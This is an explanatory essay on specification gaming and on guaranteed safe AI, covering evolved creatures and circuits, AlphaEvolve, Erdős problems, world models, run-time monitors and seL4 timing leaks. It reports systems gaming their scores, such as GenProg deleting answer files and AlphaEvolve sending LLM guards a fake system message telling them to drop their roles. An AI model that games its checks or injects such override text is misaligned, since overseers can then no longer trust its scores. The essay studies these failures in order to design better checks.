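In 1994, Karl Sims bred virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, hoping they would learn to walk. His program gave each creature ten simulated seconds, measured its average speed over the ground, and bred from the fastest. The winners were tall, rigid creatures that fell over. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which tells this story, says that exploiting a loophole in a measure is often simpler than achieving what the experimenter wanted. In this case, evolving a tall body that fell over was simpler than evolving limbs and a way to coordinate them.

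Simple solutions tend to turn up early. For example, if a search tries every possible program in order of length, it will reach a loophole that is 20 bits shorter than the intended solution about a million times sooner, because the number of programs doubles with each extra bit.

Powerful searches also examine far more candidates than people do. Suppose one design in a billion exploits a scoring error. An engineer who tries a hundred designs will almost certainly never see one. A search through ten billion designs will find about ten, and if the error raises their scores, it may well return one of them as the best. So a specification that has worked for human engineers for years may fail when people give it to a restricted AI.

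A system that knows nothing about people can't guess that nobody wanted a creature that falls over, but knowing about people isn't enough to prevent the problem. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the versions that a scoring program rates highly. Those language models were trained on a lot of text about what mathematicians want. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and still observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up.

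### Scores that were too good

The first problem they tried was to find a function *f* that makes this ratio as large as possible:

$$\frac{\min_{0 \le t \le 1} \int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int |f(x)|\,dx\right)^2}.$$

The best known function gave about 0.37, and mathematicians had proved that no function can exceed 0.411. The scoring program estimated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing highly irregular functions that got impossibly high scores because of errors in these estimates.

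A simpler example shows how such a leak can arise. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and a program checks this only at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function

$$f(x) = \cos(200\pi x)$$

equals 1 at every one of those points and −1 halfway between them. It passes the check perfectly and violates the condition about half the time.

Nobody had to understand AlphaEvolve's functions to know that something was wrong, and a program could have rejected any score above 0.411. But a false score of 0.39 would have passed that test and looked like a new record.

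Unexpectedly good results made other researchers suspicious too. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control programs for the cables that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The programs produced forces so large that the simulator's numbers overflowed to zero, and it recorded a very gentle landing. In an experiment with the program-repair software GenProg, many programs that were plainly still broken suddenly received perfect scores. One program had deleted the files containing the correct answers, after which the scoring program gave every program full marks.

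A surprisingly quick solution can warn people that a problem is flawed only if they know how hard the problem should be. Feldt was suspicious because he expected slow progress. People who are used to a restricted AI solving famous problems within days will be less surprised by a quick success, so this warning will become less useful as AI improves.

A loophole can also produce the same score as an honest solution. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a logic puzzle with three guards, some of whom lie, and three doors with different prizes. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that should have won the top prize of $110 every time, but the guards misunderstood them, and the average winnings were $83. After many changes of wording, it sent the guards a fake system message telling them to drop their roles and tell the truth, which earned $110 every time.

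The score did not reveal the trick, because a perfect honest strategy would have earned the same score. Georgiev and colleagues could see it because AlphaEvolve wrote its questions and code comments in plain English. This supports the critics, although reading a few sentences is much easier than understanding a million lines of code. A human-blind system would probably not have found this trick, which depends on knowing how a reader responds to authority.

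### Looking at what a solution does

Peter Krcah wanted virtual creatures that jump. He first measured how high a creature's centre of gravity reached, but some creatures scored well by being towers that never moved. He then measured how far the block that started lowest got from the ground, and some scores improved nearly tenfold. When he watched the creatures, he saw long poles with heavy heads that toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

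Krcah needed to see what the creatures did, but not to know how their simulated nervous systems worked. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes several similar cases. One program designed an excellent system of lenses, one of which was more than 20 metres thick. Another, which was supposed to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, put all the atoms at the same point. A third inferred underground rock layers from echoes. Its results scored very well, but an expert who looked at them saw chaotic piles that no geologist would accept.

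Experts caught these errors because they understood the subject. Defenders of checking already ask people to do this kind of validation, although it can miss rare failures.

Sometimes people did have to study the solution to find the flaw. Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants make a certain inequality about polynomials true. They asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding polynomials that ruled out every other pair, but it failed to rule out some of them. The researchers could tell from this that something was wrong, and they found the mistake by inspecting the polynomials. They had overlooked one of the problem's conditions, which requires the roots to sum to zero. One of their bounds was exact only when all the roots had the same size, but five nonzero real numbers of the same size can't sum to zero, because an odd number of pluses and minuses can't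 cancel out.

People often noticed a problem from a score or a piece of behaviour, and understood it only later, when they wanted to fix it. That is fairly encouraging for defenders of checking, but these stories are a biased sample because they include only loopholes that somebody noticed. A loophole with a believable score and ordinary behaviour would never be among them.

### Misstated mathematical problems

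Erdős's problem 728 asks how large the gap *k* = *a* + *b* − *n* can be if

$$a!\,b! \ \text{ divides } \ n!\,k!.$$

Without further conditions, *b* can equal *n*. Then *k* equals *a*, both sides are the same number, and the gap can be as large as you like. Terence Tao wrote online that the original wording allowed some unwanted "trivial" solutions.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how the problem was solved twice using AI. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had produced from an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. It settled one reading of a vague question. People on an online forum discussed what Erdős had meant and decided this was only a partial result. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to the version they had agreed on, and Aristotle had produced a proof by 6 January. In this version, *a* and *b* must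 both be smaller than *n* by some fixed fraction, which rules out the trick above.

The forum participants had to compare two statements, which they could do without following the Lean proof. Sothanaphan wrote a readable version of the final proof only afterwards.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) gives more systematic evidence from a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, where contributors have corrected 291 misstated ones. It sorts the errors by source. The translator may have mistranslated a clear statement, the original may have left out something that mathematicians take for granted, or the original may itself be wrong, for example because of a misprint. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report correcting a misprint in Erdős's problem 1041.

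Problem 978 asks whether a polynomial *f* of degree *k* has infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (*k* − 2)th power of any prime. The answer is no if 2 to the power *k* − 2 divides every value. Before anyone had a solution, contributors trying to write the question in Lean found that it needed several extra conditions, including one that excludes this case.

People can also catch a bad statement by thinking about what would make it true. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), another collection of open problems, rejected a formal version of Vaught's conjecture. Under the conjecture, the number of countable structures satisfying a set of axioms is either countable or as large as the number of real numbers. Under the continuum hypothesis, no size lies between those two, so the formal version follows immediately from that hypothesis.

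But many flaws appear only when an AI solves the problem. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, regularly tries to prove or disprove the statements in *Formal Conjectures*. When people inspect its successes, they mostly find errors in the statements. They can find these errors partly because trivial proofs tend to be short. The simplicity that helps a search find a loophole also helps people understand it, even when they couldn't have followed a real solution. The dangerous exception is a loophole that is simpler than the intended solution but still far too complicated for people to read.

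A solution can be surprising even when nobody made a mistake. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof establishes two of the four alternatives in the official statement of a million-dollar prize problem, both of which include an outside force. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, said the problem had apparently been settled, while OpenAI said it would not claim the money. The official statement included the forced versions, so the proof did not exploit a loophole. Still, people who pose a problem with several acceptable answers should expect to get the one that is easiest to find.

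### Tests that need no understanding of the solution

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, says that mathematicians still have to design scores that reflect the mathematics they intend. Programs can help them find mistakes in those scores. For example, a program can meet the water company's specification, a 40-metre limit on the lake's level, by draining the lake.

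The company could first ask an AI to prove the opposite, that no program can meet the specification. This catches demands that are too strong. If the company had allowed an inflow of 600 cubic metres a second when the gates can release only 500, a long enough storm would raise the lake past any limit, and an AI could prove it. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses this approach in one of its tests, which asks models to prove either a conjecture or its negation. But an empty lake meets the company's specification, so no proof of the opposite exists and this check can't reveal the flaw.

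Searching for disproofs can also miss flaws that a disproof could reveal. *Formal Conjectures* reports an audit of 100 statements that found at least 14 unfaithful to their originals. Seven of these were still valid problems, at least as hard as the intended ones. Four were impossible to prove as written, and three were too weak. AlphaProof found no disproofs in any of its runs on the same 100 statements, so it caught none of the four. A stronger prover might have caught some of them, but not the three that were too weak.

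A second test looks for contradictory assumptions. If one assumption is that storms bring at least 400 cubic metres a second and another is that inflow never exceeds 300, no storm fits the model and the program's proof doesn't apply to any storm. The company can rule this out by showing that at least one imaginable storm satisfies every assumption, but it has to pick a realistic one. The theorem about particles had consistent assumptions, because the zero function satisfied them, but it was true only of that function.

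The company could also change the specification slightly and see whether the same program still passes. If it changed the limit from 40 metres to 5 and the program still met it after a short time to adjust, someone should ask why. This test would expose a program that drains the lake, and nobody would have to read the code. It can raise false alarms, since a good program may well meet a stricter limit than the one it was designed for.

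A program can also delete an assumption and run the checker again to test whether the proof still works without it. *Formal Conjectures* notes that the Lean version of problem 124 originally contained an unintended extra assumption, which Aristotle's proof didn't use. But these changes only affect what is already written down, so Krcah could have varied every number in his measure of jumping without learning that it also rewarded somersaults.

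Running examples catches other flaws. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a way to cover an *n* by *n* grid with as few rectangles as possible, leaving exactly one uncovered square in each row and column. They wanted a method that works for every *n* but scored it only when *n* was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve's program was optimal for perfect squares, but running it on other sizes immediately showed that it was unreliable for them.

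Examples are much less reliable when the solution can behave differently during a test. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Each time one mutated, he measured its copying rate in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates in the main population eventually rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs, which were always the same. When he varied the inputs, some organisms performed the tasks that sped up their copying only part of the time, so some of them still passed the test. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main population. An automatic measurement exposed the failure, but it had to be taken during normal operation. For a dam, that would be after the company had started using the program.

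Finally, a program can compare specifications that two engineers wrote separately, and might find a solution, such as an empty lake, that only one specification accepts. The comparison won't reveal a requirement that both engineers forgot, such as the town's need for water. Georgiev and colleagues took a similar precaution with scoring. They calculated the areas of overlapping triangles with a geometry library, then checked them by sampling points. In another problem, they rechecked polynomials on a finer grid. This would expose the cosine function above, because a grid ten times finer includes 0.005, where the function is −1.

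### A flaw that could pass all these tests

The closest example to a flaw that people could find only by understanding the solution is in an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune. They bred small neural networks that were supposed to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers changed which objects were edible every generation so that the networks couldn't inherit the answers. Some networks did very well despite having almost no connections and ignoring most of the information about the objects. A closer analysis showed that the experiment always presented food and poison alternately, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of whatever had just worked.

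The researchers had a clue because the networks were strangely simple. Suppose a successful network had a million connections and a believable score of 95 percent. Looking for a proof that the task was impossible, or for a contradiction in its assumptions, would have found nothing. The network would also have passed tests on new examples from the same program, because those would have alternated between food and poison too. Comparing two independently written definitions of success wouldn't have exposed the flaw, since both would have rewarded eating food and avoiding poison. Working out how the network made its choices would have shown that it ignored the objects.

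Shuffling the order of the objects would also have exposed the trick, without anyone having to understand the network. Ellefsen and colleagues fixed the experiment this way. People can add shuffling to a standard list of tests and extend the list as they discover more loopholes. But the researchers knew what to shuffle because they had understood the solution. When nobody can follow a result, people have to think of the right test without that help.

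## World models too large for people to audit

People who can't follow a result may still be able to follow the world model, which is the description of the world that the result's proof relies on. Guaranteed safe AI depends on this hope. An AI may produce a controller that nobody understands, as long as people can read and correct the world model. They would use this check to establish the third premise, that the model holds wherever they use the result.

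The model is often much simpler than the result. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well. The dam's model is one equation with two limits, while the program that controls the gates is 50,000 lines long. But a model of a national power grid or a hospital could be too long for anyone to read.

Guaranteed safe AI has three parts: the world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects in the model's terms, and a verifier. The verifier's guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure. A sorting program doesn't need a world model because its specification covers only inputs and outputs. The dam's specification covers what happens to the lake, so checking the dam against it requires a world model.

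### Levels of world model and specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if people managed to build it. They explicitly require a full human audit only at level 3, but their definitions also indicate what people would have left to check at the other levels.

| Level | World model | What people would have to audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design | Nothing is written down |
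| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | They can't read it, only test its predictions |
| 2 | A machine-learned system that generates causal models | Not the content; they test whether it takes existing scientific models seriously enough |
| 3 | Causal models, perhaps written with AI's help | All of it |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics | The laws, and the statement of what the proof establishes |
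| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Only the specification |

Levels 4 and 5 rank above human audit because a proof replaces most of the reading. Both are hard to reach. At level 5, almost no useful claim about a dam is true in every possible world, since some worlds have storms too big for any gate. Dalrymple and colleagues expect level 4 to require an immense amount of computation, although engineers could build the model in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also describes such models as challenging to construct. Even with such a model, the company would have to define "flooded town" in terms that connect to physics, including the town's location, which the laws of physics don't determine.

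Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and other systems whose surroundings they know or control. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that writing models by hand will work for an economy, an ecosystem or a system that deals directly with people. In those cases, an AI would have to write the model or learn it from data. Language models could write it as a program that people can read, and the program would reach level 3 if experts audited all of it.

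At 200 lines an hour, auditing a model of a million lines would take 5,000 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. A hundred experts could share the reading and finish in just over a week, but each would see only one percent of the model. They might miss a mistake in how the hospital's staffing rules interact with its drug supplies if nobody had read both parts.

The safety specification has its own scale:

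| Level | Specification | What people would have to audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing is written down |
| 1 | None; human judges evaluate the system's safety | The system's behaviour |
| 2 | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | The text, but they can't read the AI's interpretation |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to express | All of it |
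| 4 | Formal logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts | The logic, but they can't read the networks |
| 5 | AI-written parts combined into a larger specification | Every part |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | All of it |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want in any context | All of it, if anyone could |

At level 4, for example, the dam's specification might forbid a sudden wave while a person is on the riverbank and use a neural network to determine what counts as a person. An engineer could understand the rule and still not know that the network fails to recognize people under umbrellas.

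People can have less to audit when they specify the whole system instead of each component. Nobody has formally defined what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in every photograph, but engineers can define a collision between a car and a pedestrian. The world model must then describe how recognition errors lead to collisions, so some of the difficulty moves from the specification to the model.

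### Allowing for behaviour instead of predicting it

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that there may sometimes be "a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and predictive accuracy", so they would have a world model allow for a set of possible human behaviours. They add that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an AGI. A model that only lists what people might do needn't assign a probability to each behaviour.

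The same method works for the weather. Suppose the lake has a surface area of one square kilometre and its level is 38 metres. The gates stay closed for an hour, and the model allows any inflow from 0 to 300 cubic metres a second. The level after an hour is then somewhere in the range

$$38 \;\leq\; h \;\leq\; 38 + \frac{300 \times 3600}{1{,}000{,}000} = 39.08.$$

If the real inflow is 120, the level will be about 38.43 metres, which is within the model's range. A model whose range always includes what really happens is called a sound overapproximation, and anything the verifier proves for the whole range is also true of the real lake. After two hours with the gates closed, the range extends to 40.16 metres, so the verifier can't approve a program that might keep them closed that long.

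Nora Ammann, another of the seventeen authors, explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that such a model must be accurate but need not be exact. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows what the temperature will be. However, an inexact model makes the verifier reject some safe designs. For example, if no more than 200 cubic metres a second ever flows into the lake, closing the gates for two hours would bring the level to at most 39.44 metres, which is safe, but the verifier would still reject the program.

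This approach makes the model much easier to audit. A hydrologist only has to judge whether the inflow could ever exceed 300 cubic metres a second, without needing to understand a weather forecast. Auditing becomes difficult again when the set is too broad for any design to pass. Suppose two rivers feed the lake and each can bring up to 260 cubic metres a second. If the model allows every combination, the total can reach 520, but the gates can release only 500, so no program could keep the lake below its limit in a long storm. The company could add an assumption that the rivers never peak together, which might keep the total below 300, but somebody would have to check that assumption too. A model of a power grid may need thousands of such assumptions before any controller passes, and by then it may again be too large to audit.

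### How the guarantee weakens over time

Nobody can be certain that an overapproximation is sound. The formula that gave the dam a 42 percent guarantee for a year, (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, multiplies together the chances that the model holds at each of *n* steps. With the same error rate of *ε* = 0.0001 per step,

$$0.9999^{1{,}000} \approx 0.90 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37.$$

To keep the guarantee above 99 percent, the system would have to stop after 100 steps. Running for 10,000 steps takes almost 14 months if each step is an hour, but less than three hours if the controller acts every second and the same *ε* applies to each second.

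This calculation requires *ε* to limit the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If *ε* only limits the overall chance at each step, errors at different steps might never occur in the same possible future. The chance of at least one error could then be as high as *n* times *ε*. The guarantee would still be 90 percent for 1,000 steps but zero for 10,000.

People also need a way to find *ε*, and they can rarely get a number by reading the model. They could instead compare the model with reality, which doesn't require understanding it. About 30,000 independent steps without an error would give 95 percent confidence that *ε* is at most 0.0001, if conditions stay the same. But at one step an hour, this would take nearly three and a half years, and a flood that comes once a century would probably not occur in that time.

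### The critics' case

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024, in a passage Ammann quotes, that proofs about physical systems will only ever concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that the program wouldn't fail because of bugs in its code, but not about the landing or what would happen if a transistor was faulty. He also argued that a proof needs detailed measurements of the world's starting state as well as a model of how it changes.

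Ammann replies that complete measurements are necessary only for exact predictions. If the dam's gauge is accurate to within two centimetres, the company can start the calculation from a range of levels instead of one. This works when a small error at the start stays small. In a chaotic system, where tiny differences grow quickly, the range may soon become too wide to be useful.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a more general objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that about a million software developers use, and he likes formal verification. But he thinks that adding a world model doesn't solve the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit." Somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend that effort asking directly which dangers people worry about and why those dangers would or wouldn't arise.

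Moving a problem can help if the move makes it easier for people to judge. A hydrologist can judge a maximum inflow better than 50,000 lines of code. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) divides the work similarly in a study of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft's wing. An AI writes a program that generates the part's shape, and a checker measures the geometry against a formal description that people have approved. People decide separately whether the spar is otherwise adequate. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is much stronger when the model is so large that people can't judge it any better than they could judge the result.

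He also argues that neural networks, even those with only a few billion parameters, are far too large for verification tools. This matters much more if a neural network controls the gates directly than if a restricted AI writes ordinary software, which the verifier can examine while ignoring the network that wrote it.

Dalrymple and colleagues give two general replies to doubts about world models. The first is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The second is that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. The second reply seems to miss the problem of auditing, since it may show that an AI could have such a model, but not that people could read it. The first reply has a similar problem, because making an assumption explicit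 doesn't help if the model is so long that nobody reads the part containing it.

### Proving that DNA is harmless

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for DNA synthesis machines that require a proof of safety shows why the choice of model matters. Hatfield-Dodds said the proposal would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He said that people don't even know what all the DNA in the human body does, and that the proof would require quantum chemistry. Dickson thought that predicting how harmful a virus is would require simulating an entire human body in molecular detail.

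Ammann proposes a much smaller model. To guarantee that a virus can't infect anyone, researchers would pair every protein the virus can make with every protein on the surface of human cells. For each pair, they would model a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius and check whether the viral protein could help the virus enter. If no pair allows entry, the virus can't infect a person. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann acknowledges that her wider plan to protect people from biological threats, which builds on this test, is too hard for current technology.

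A biologist can understand this model's main assumption in a minute and see what it leaves out. For instance, a gene for a bacterial toxin can be dangerous even if no virus ever enters a cell. The model might support a guarantee about infection but not about the safety of DNA in general. The same kind of gap could be almost impossible to find in a full simulation of the human body.

Ammann thinks the approach suits fields that scientists understand well and that chaos doesn't dominate, such as power grids and supply chains. She considers it less suitable when outcomes depend on what particular individuals do, and she doesn't recommend it for chatbots. She also limits it to AI that isn't capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. An AI beyond that limit could know things about the world that even a perfectly audited model leaves out, as Yudkowsky feared.

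### Monitors and short horizons

In several other replies, Ammann accepts that the model may be wrong and suggests ways to limit the damage. A run-time monitor, which works even if nobody understands the model, compares what the model allows with what sensors measure. If the inflow reaches 310 cubic metres a second, the monitor detects that the model has failed and switches the dam to more cautious operation.

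The monitor can only help if it reacts in time. With 600 cubic metres a second coming in and 500 going out, the lake rises 36 centimetres an hour. A warning at 39 metres leaves almost three hours before the level reaches 40, but a warning at 39.9 metres leaves 17 minutes. The gates are already fully open by then, so the cautious program can't do any better, though the company could still warn the town. A monitor also can't detect a departure from the model if no sensor measures it.

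Another reply is to shorten the period that a guarantee covers. Dickson thought that guarantees might hold only over short periods, which would make them impractical, but Ammann thinks short periods could still be very useful. The company could approve its program for six hours at a time and switch to a safe mode whenever the verifier can't approve the next six. A model that covers only six hours can leave out gradual changes, such as silt building up in the lake, so people would have less to read.

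But repeatedly approving a program doesn't by itself make it safer. A hundred periods of 100 steps amount to 10,000 steps, and the guarantee for all of them is still 37 percent if *ε* stays the same. Short periods help when new measurements correct the model between them. Six-hour periods would require 1,460 approvals a year, so a program would almost certainly make these corrections. People could understand the method for updating the model without reading each new version of the model.

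### A simple controller as a backup

Black-box simplex pairs an advanced controller with a simple one. The verifier only has to confirm, a couple of steps ahead, that the simple controller could still take over and recover. This removes the need to prove that the advanced controller will always keep the system safe.

Suppose the dam's simple controller only opens every gate, which takes an hour, and that no water gets out until the gates are fully open. The lake can rise by at most 1.08 metres in that hour, so the simple controller can keep the level at or below 40 metres if it takes over at 38.92 or lower. Now suppose the lake is at 37 metres and the AI's program would keep the gates closed. In the worst case, the level will be 38.08 metres after one hour and 39.16 after two. Because 39.16 is too high for a safe takeover, the simple controller takes over after one hour. The lake then peaks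 at 39.16 metres at most.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a survey, credits this design with improving safety but not interpretability. This is true of the dam, where the 50,000 lines remain as obscure as before but people can rely on a few lines that they understand.

They still need the right model, because the calculation assumes that the inflow never exceeds 300. They also need a safe state to return to. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so its backup must be able to bring the car to a safe state. Opening every gate protects the dam but endangers anyone fishing downstream. Some actions have no backup, such as releasing an engineered organism into the wild, because no simple controller can call it back.

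### AI help with models that people can read

Ammann's remaining reply is to use AI assistants to try to restore human understanding of the model. The assistants would suggest parts of a model and look for gaps and contradictions. They could also work out consequences of the model that are likely to surprise the people who wrote it. For example, an assistant might tell the water company that its model never lets a fallen tree block a gate. An engineer can judge that consequence without reading the rest of the model.

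Ammann doesn't want AI to do all the modelling, because the company would then be exposed to the AI's mistakes or deliberate deception. She wants models to stay fully open to human audit. Dickson doubted that AI would help much with modelling before it became dangerous. AI has improved quickly since then, but a faster assistant can also produce a larger model, which takes people longer to read. If the assistant chooses which surprises to show them, it also gains some influence, since it could leave out the one that matters.

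### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple launched a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to test these ideas on real systems, and work began in mid-2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. ARIA originally planned to combine scientific world models with proofs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It also wanted to use AI to help experts build mathematical models of complex real-world systems.

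The plan changed twice. ARIA had planned to give a single non-profit £18 million to develop the machine learning, according to its *Funded projects*. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the agency cancelled this because every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking formal models. Dalrymple proposed a formally verified firewall to show what the tools could do, since power grids and water systems now use the internet to send data that once went through dedicated wires.

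ARIA then cancelled the planned second round of funding for physical applications and shifted its focus to cybersecurity. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of deploying powerful AI, assuming that companies might not make high-risk models openly available, but progress had proved this wrong. Ammann, who took over as director, adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely.

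None of these reasons is that world models proved impossible to build or audit. But the change postpones the hardest test of the third premise, because a firewall runs on computers that engineers designed and can describe far more completely than a river or a hospital. The revised plan still includes physical systems as a later goal.

The programme has produced some models of physical operations. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built a library and mathematical models of the processes involved. The team could learn from the interviews what a model should include, but ARIA's account doesn't give the models' size or explain how experts reviewed the finished versions, so it doesn't show how large a model people can audit. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a power-grid project whose outputs include a method for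 coordinating large numbers of devices that can adjust their electricity use.

Other teams are working on the tools. ARIA funded 22 theory projects meant to contribute to one dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. HASH's *Safeguarded AI* describes Petrinaut, an editor and simulator for Petri nets, which are diagrams where tokens move between places when events occur. In a drug supply chain, a token might stand for a batch of vaccine that moves from a factory to a lorry to a clinic. A pharmacist who couldn't read the equivalent code could still follow the diagram and notice that it has no route for returning a faulty batch to the factory.

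Ammann expects AI agents to produce proofs orders of magnitude larger than any so far. As this happens, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people need to understand and audit carefully. She wants tools that direct people's attention to unusual cases and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can oversee a much larger group of AI agents. She acknowledges that how much those agents can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are.

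## Effects that the specification does not cover

The water company's specification limits the level of the lake. A program could meet it by moving the gates hundreds of times a day, which would wear out their motors within a year. The program's proof would be valid and the model of the lake could be accurate, but the model does not include the motors. The fourth premise, that the result does no harm outside what the specification and the world model cover, would be false.

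People can cover some side effects by requiring that nothing else change. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) applies this idea to seL4, a formally verified kernel (the core of an operating system, which keeps programs apart). When a program asks to receive a signal, the kernel should deliver it and change nothing else that the program can see and expects to stay the same. Sison's team is proving that it does. Such a requirement rules out side effects that nobody listed, but only on things the model includes, so it wouldn't protect the motors.

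Effects outside the model can occur because the model describes only some of the physics that governs a real device. They can also occur because the AI is free to choose among designs when many pass the check.

### Evolved circuits

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) wanted a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. He used a corner of a reconfigurable chip, where 1,800 bits of settings control 100 small cells. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, far faster than the tones vary, and he provided no clock. Many people thought the task was impossible. A program evolved the settings, testing every candidate on the real chip and scoring only the output voltage. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit worked perfectly.

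To find out which cells mattered, Thompson had a program hold cells at constant values, one after another, and keep each change that did no harm. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output, but the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. The output of one cell was not connected to anything, yet holding that cell constant severely disrupted the circuit. He suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power wiring or through electromagnetic fields.

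An engineer who read the design as an ordinary logic diagram would have concluded that the unconnected cells were useless. But the engineer could have inferred from the lack of a clock that the circuit had to measure time through the electrical properties of the silicon, which change with temperature. The circuit had evolved at about 31 degrees Celsius, and it made occasional errors at 43 degrees, next to a light bulb, and at 23.5 degrees, with the laboratory windows open. When Thompson loaded the design onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent.

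Engineers who later studied the circuit never fully explained how it measured time, but they established that it returned to the same state during every cycle of the input. It was therefore very unlikely to start malfunctioning after months of normal operation. This is good evidence for the critics, because the engineers used partial understanding to answer a question that no short test could have settled.

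Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a similar experiment with ten transistors. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, here 25,000 times a second. Half of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits got high scores without oscillating steadily. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The signals were steady enough to score well because each measurement lasted only two milliseconds. Some of the real oscillators also depended on nearby equipment, and stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

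An oscilloscope showed that the radios' output was unsteady, so people could detect them without first understanding the circuits. Someone who understood the circuits would also have known that they contained an aerial, which an oscillator doesn't need.

A restricted AI that had to prove its circuit correct could not have returned either design, because a proof can't rely on physics missing from the model. Thompson's circuit doesn't work in a model made of ideal logic gates, and the radio has nothing to amplify in a model without nearby computers. But a design can work exactly as proved and still affect something that the model leaves out.

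### Correct programs that leak secrets

Suppose a program checks passwords. Its specification is that for every guess *g* and correct password *p*,

$$\text{the program accepts } g \iff g = p.$$

Suppose a specification requires a program to accept a guess if it matches a stored password and reject it otherwise. One program compares the guess with the password letter by letter and stops at the first difference, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right than one whose first letter is wrong. Somebody who can time it precisely can find the password one letter at a time. For a password of eight lower-case letters, that takes at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses, compared with up to 26⁸, or about 209 billion, for trying every combination. Another program always compares all eight letters, so the time it takes doesn't depend on which letters are right. Both programs have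 valid proofs because the specification covers the answer but not the time taken to produce it.

The developers of the seL4 kernel proved that its code is correct and that it stops secrets from passing between programs that are supposed to be separate. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions: the processor must behave as the model predicts, about 340 lines of low-level code on ARM chips and about 1,200 lines of startup code must be correct, and no other device may overwrite the kernel's memory. The proof about secrets also assumes that the model includes every route by which information can travel, but the developers say that it doesn't. The proof covers secrets that pass through the kernel's own storage but not secrets that leak through timing.

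Many of these leaks involve the cache, a small, fast memory where a processor keeps recently used data. One program can push another program's data out of the cache. The second program then runs more slowly, and by measuring the delay it can learn something about the first without reading its memory. *Time Protection* (2018) calls the separation of programs in memory a solved problem, but says the same is not true of timing.

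Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014), in *The Last Mile*, collected 2,000 hours of measurements to find out how much seL4 leaked. On one ARM processor, a program could send 2,400 bits a second to another program that it was not allowed to contact. Dividing up part of the cache and clearing the rest between programs reduced this to 25 bits a second. At that rate, a 1,024-bit encryption key could still leak in

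$$\frac{1024}{25} \approx 41 \text{ seconds}.$$

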